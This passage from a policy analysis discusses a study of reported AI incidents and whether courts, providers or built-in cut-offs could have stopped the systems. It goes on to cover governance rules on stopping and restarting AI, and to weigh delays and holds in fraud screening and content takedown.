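| A court | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical cut-off built into the system | 32 |

Perez judged that the system could in principle have been stopped in every incident. In 632 of the 972 incidents without a stop, the means or the authority to stop the system did not exist. Legal authority was missing in 506 of these and the technology in 126. For agents and other highly autonomous systems, however, the technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases. This suggests new legal powers would not be enough to control agents unless developers also built in ways to stop them.

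These figures have important limits. The database contains only reported incidents, and a stop that quietly prevents harm is less likely to be reported. In the retained incidents, the two models agreed about 80% of the time on what had stopped the system, but only about 60% of the time on whether a stop had been feasible. Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed and found that five needed correction. The finding about legal authority also depends heavily on classifying deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap, although reliable technical screening for them does not exist either.

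Perez then examined forty instruments that govern AI, including laws, standards and company policies. Only seven contain binding requirements on stopping, and only three of those apply to an AI system in operation: the EU's AI Act, a South Korean law and a Vietnamese one. None specifies who may authorise a system to restart, or on what evidence. Perez proposes that emergency orders give reasons, expire after a short period unless the authority renews them, and state the conditions for resuming.

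Stopping a system is a different remedy from pausing one contested decision. If the marketplace switched off its fraud software, the seller's account would still be closed and buyers would lose protection against real counterfeiters. Pausing his closure would leave the software running and closing other accounts. Perez accepts that someone contesting a loan wants the decision revisited, not the model halted. The 80% figure therefore does not show how often people who appeal fail to get a pause. The data also sometimes mixes the two remedies. Perez counts Deanna Amato's Robodebt case as a court-ordered stop, although the court set aside one debt and the government had already stopped raising debts by that method.

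### When speed is the purpose

Some automated decisions lose their value if they are delayed. Under the US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, platforms must remove intimate images shared without consent within 48 hours of a valid request. If a platform waited a week for the uploader's reply, other people could copy the image. Perez would likewise exempt cases from a compulsory delay if waiting would be dangerous.

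A fraud block postpones a transfer that may be impossible to undo, so it is itself a form of delay, even though it seems to be the clearest exception. Designers need to decide whose money the bank may hold and for how long.

Suppose a bank handles a million transfers a day and its software flags 2,000, of which 200 are scams averaging 3,000 euros. Holding the flagged transfers for four hours while staff check them could save 600,000 euros. It would also delay 1,800 genuine payments, so it is worthwhile if the average delay costs a customer less than about 333 euros. Holding the other 998,000 transfers too might catch another 20 scams and save 60,000 euros, but that would be worthwhile only if the average delay cost a customer less than about six cents.

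If staff can check a payment in four hours, a four-day hold would catch few additional scams, so the bank should release the money at the deadline unless someone has found a specific reason to extend the hold. The bank may need to block a transfer within a second, but it can wait for the customer's answer before closing his account or adding him to a shared fraud list.
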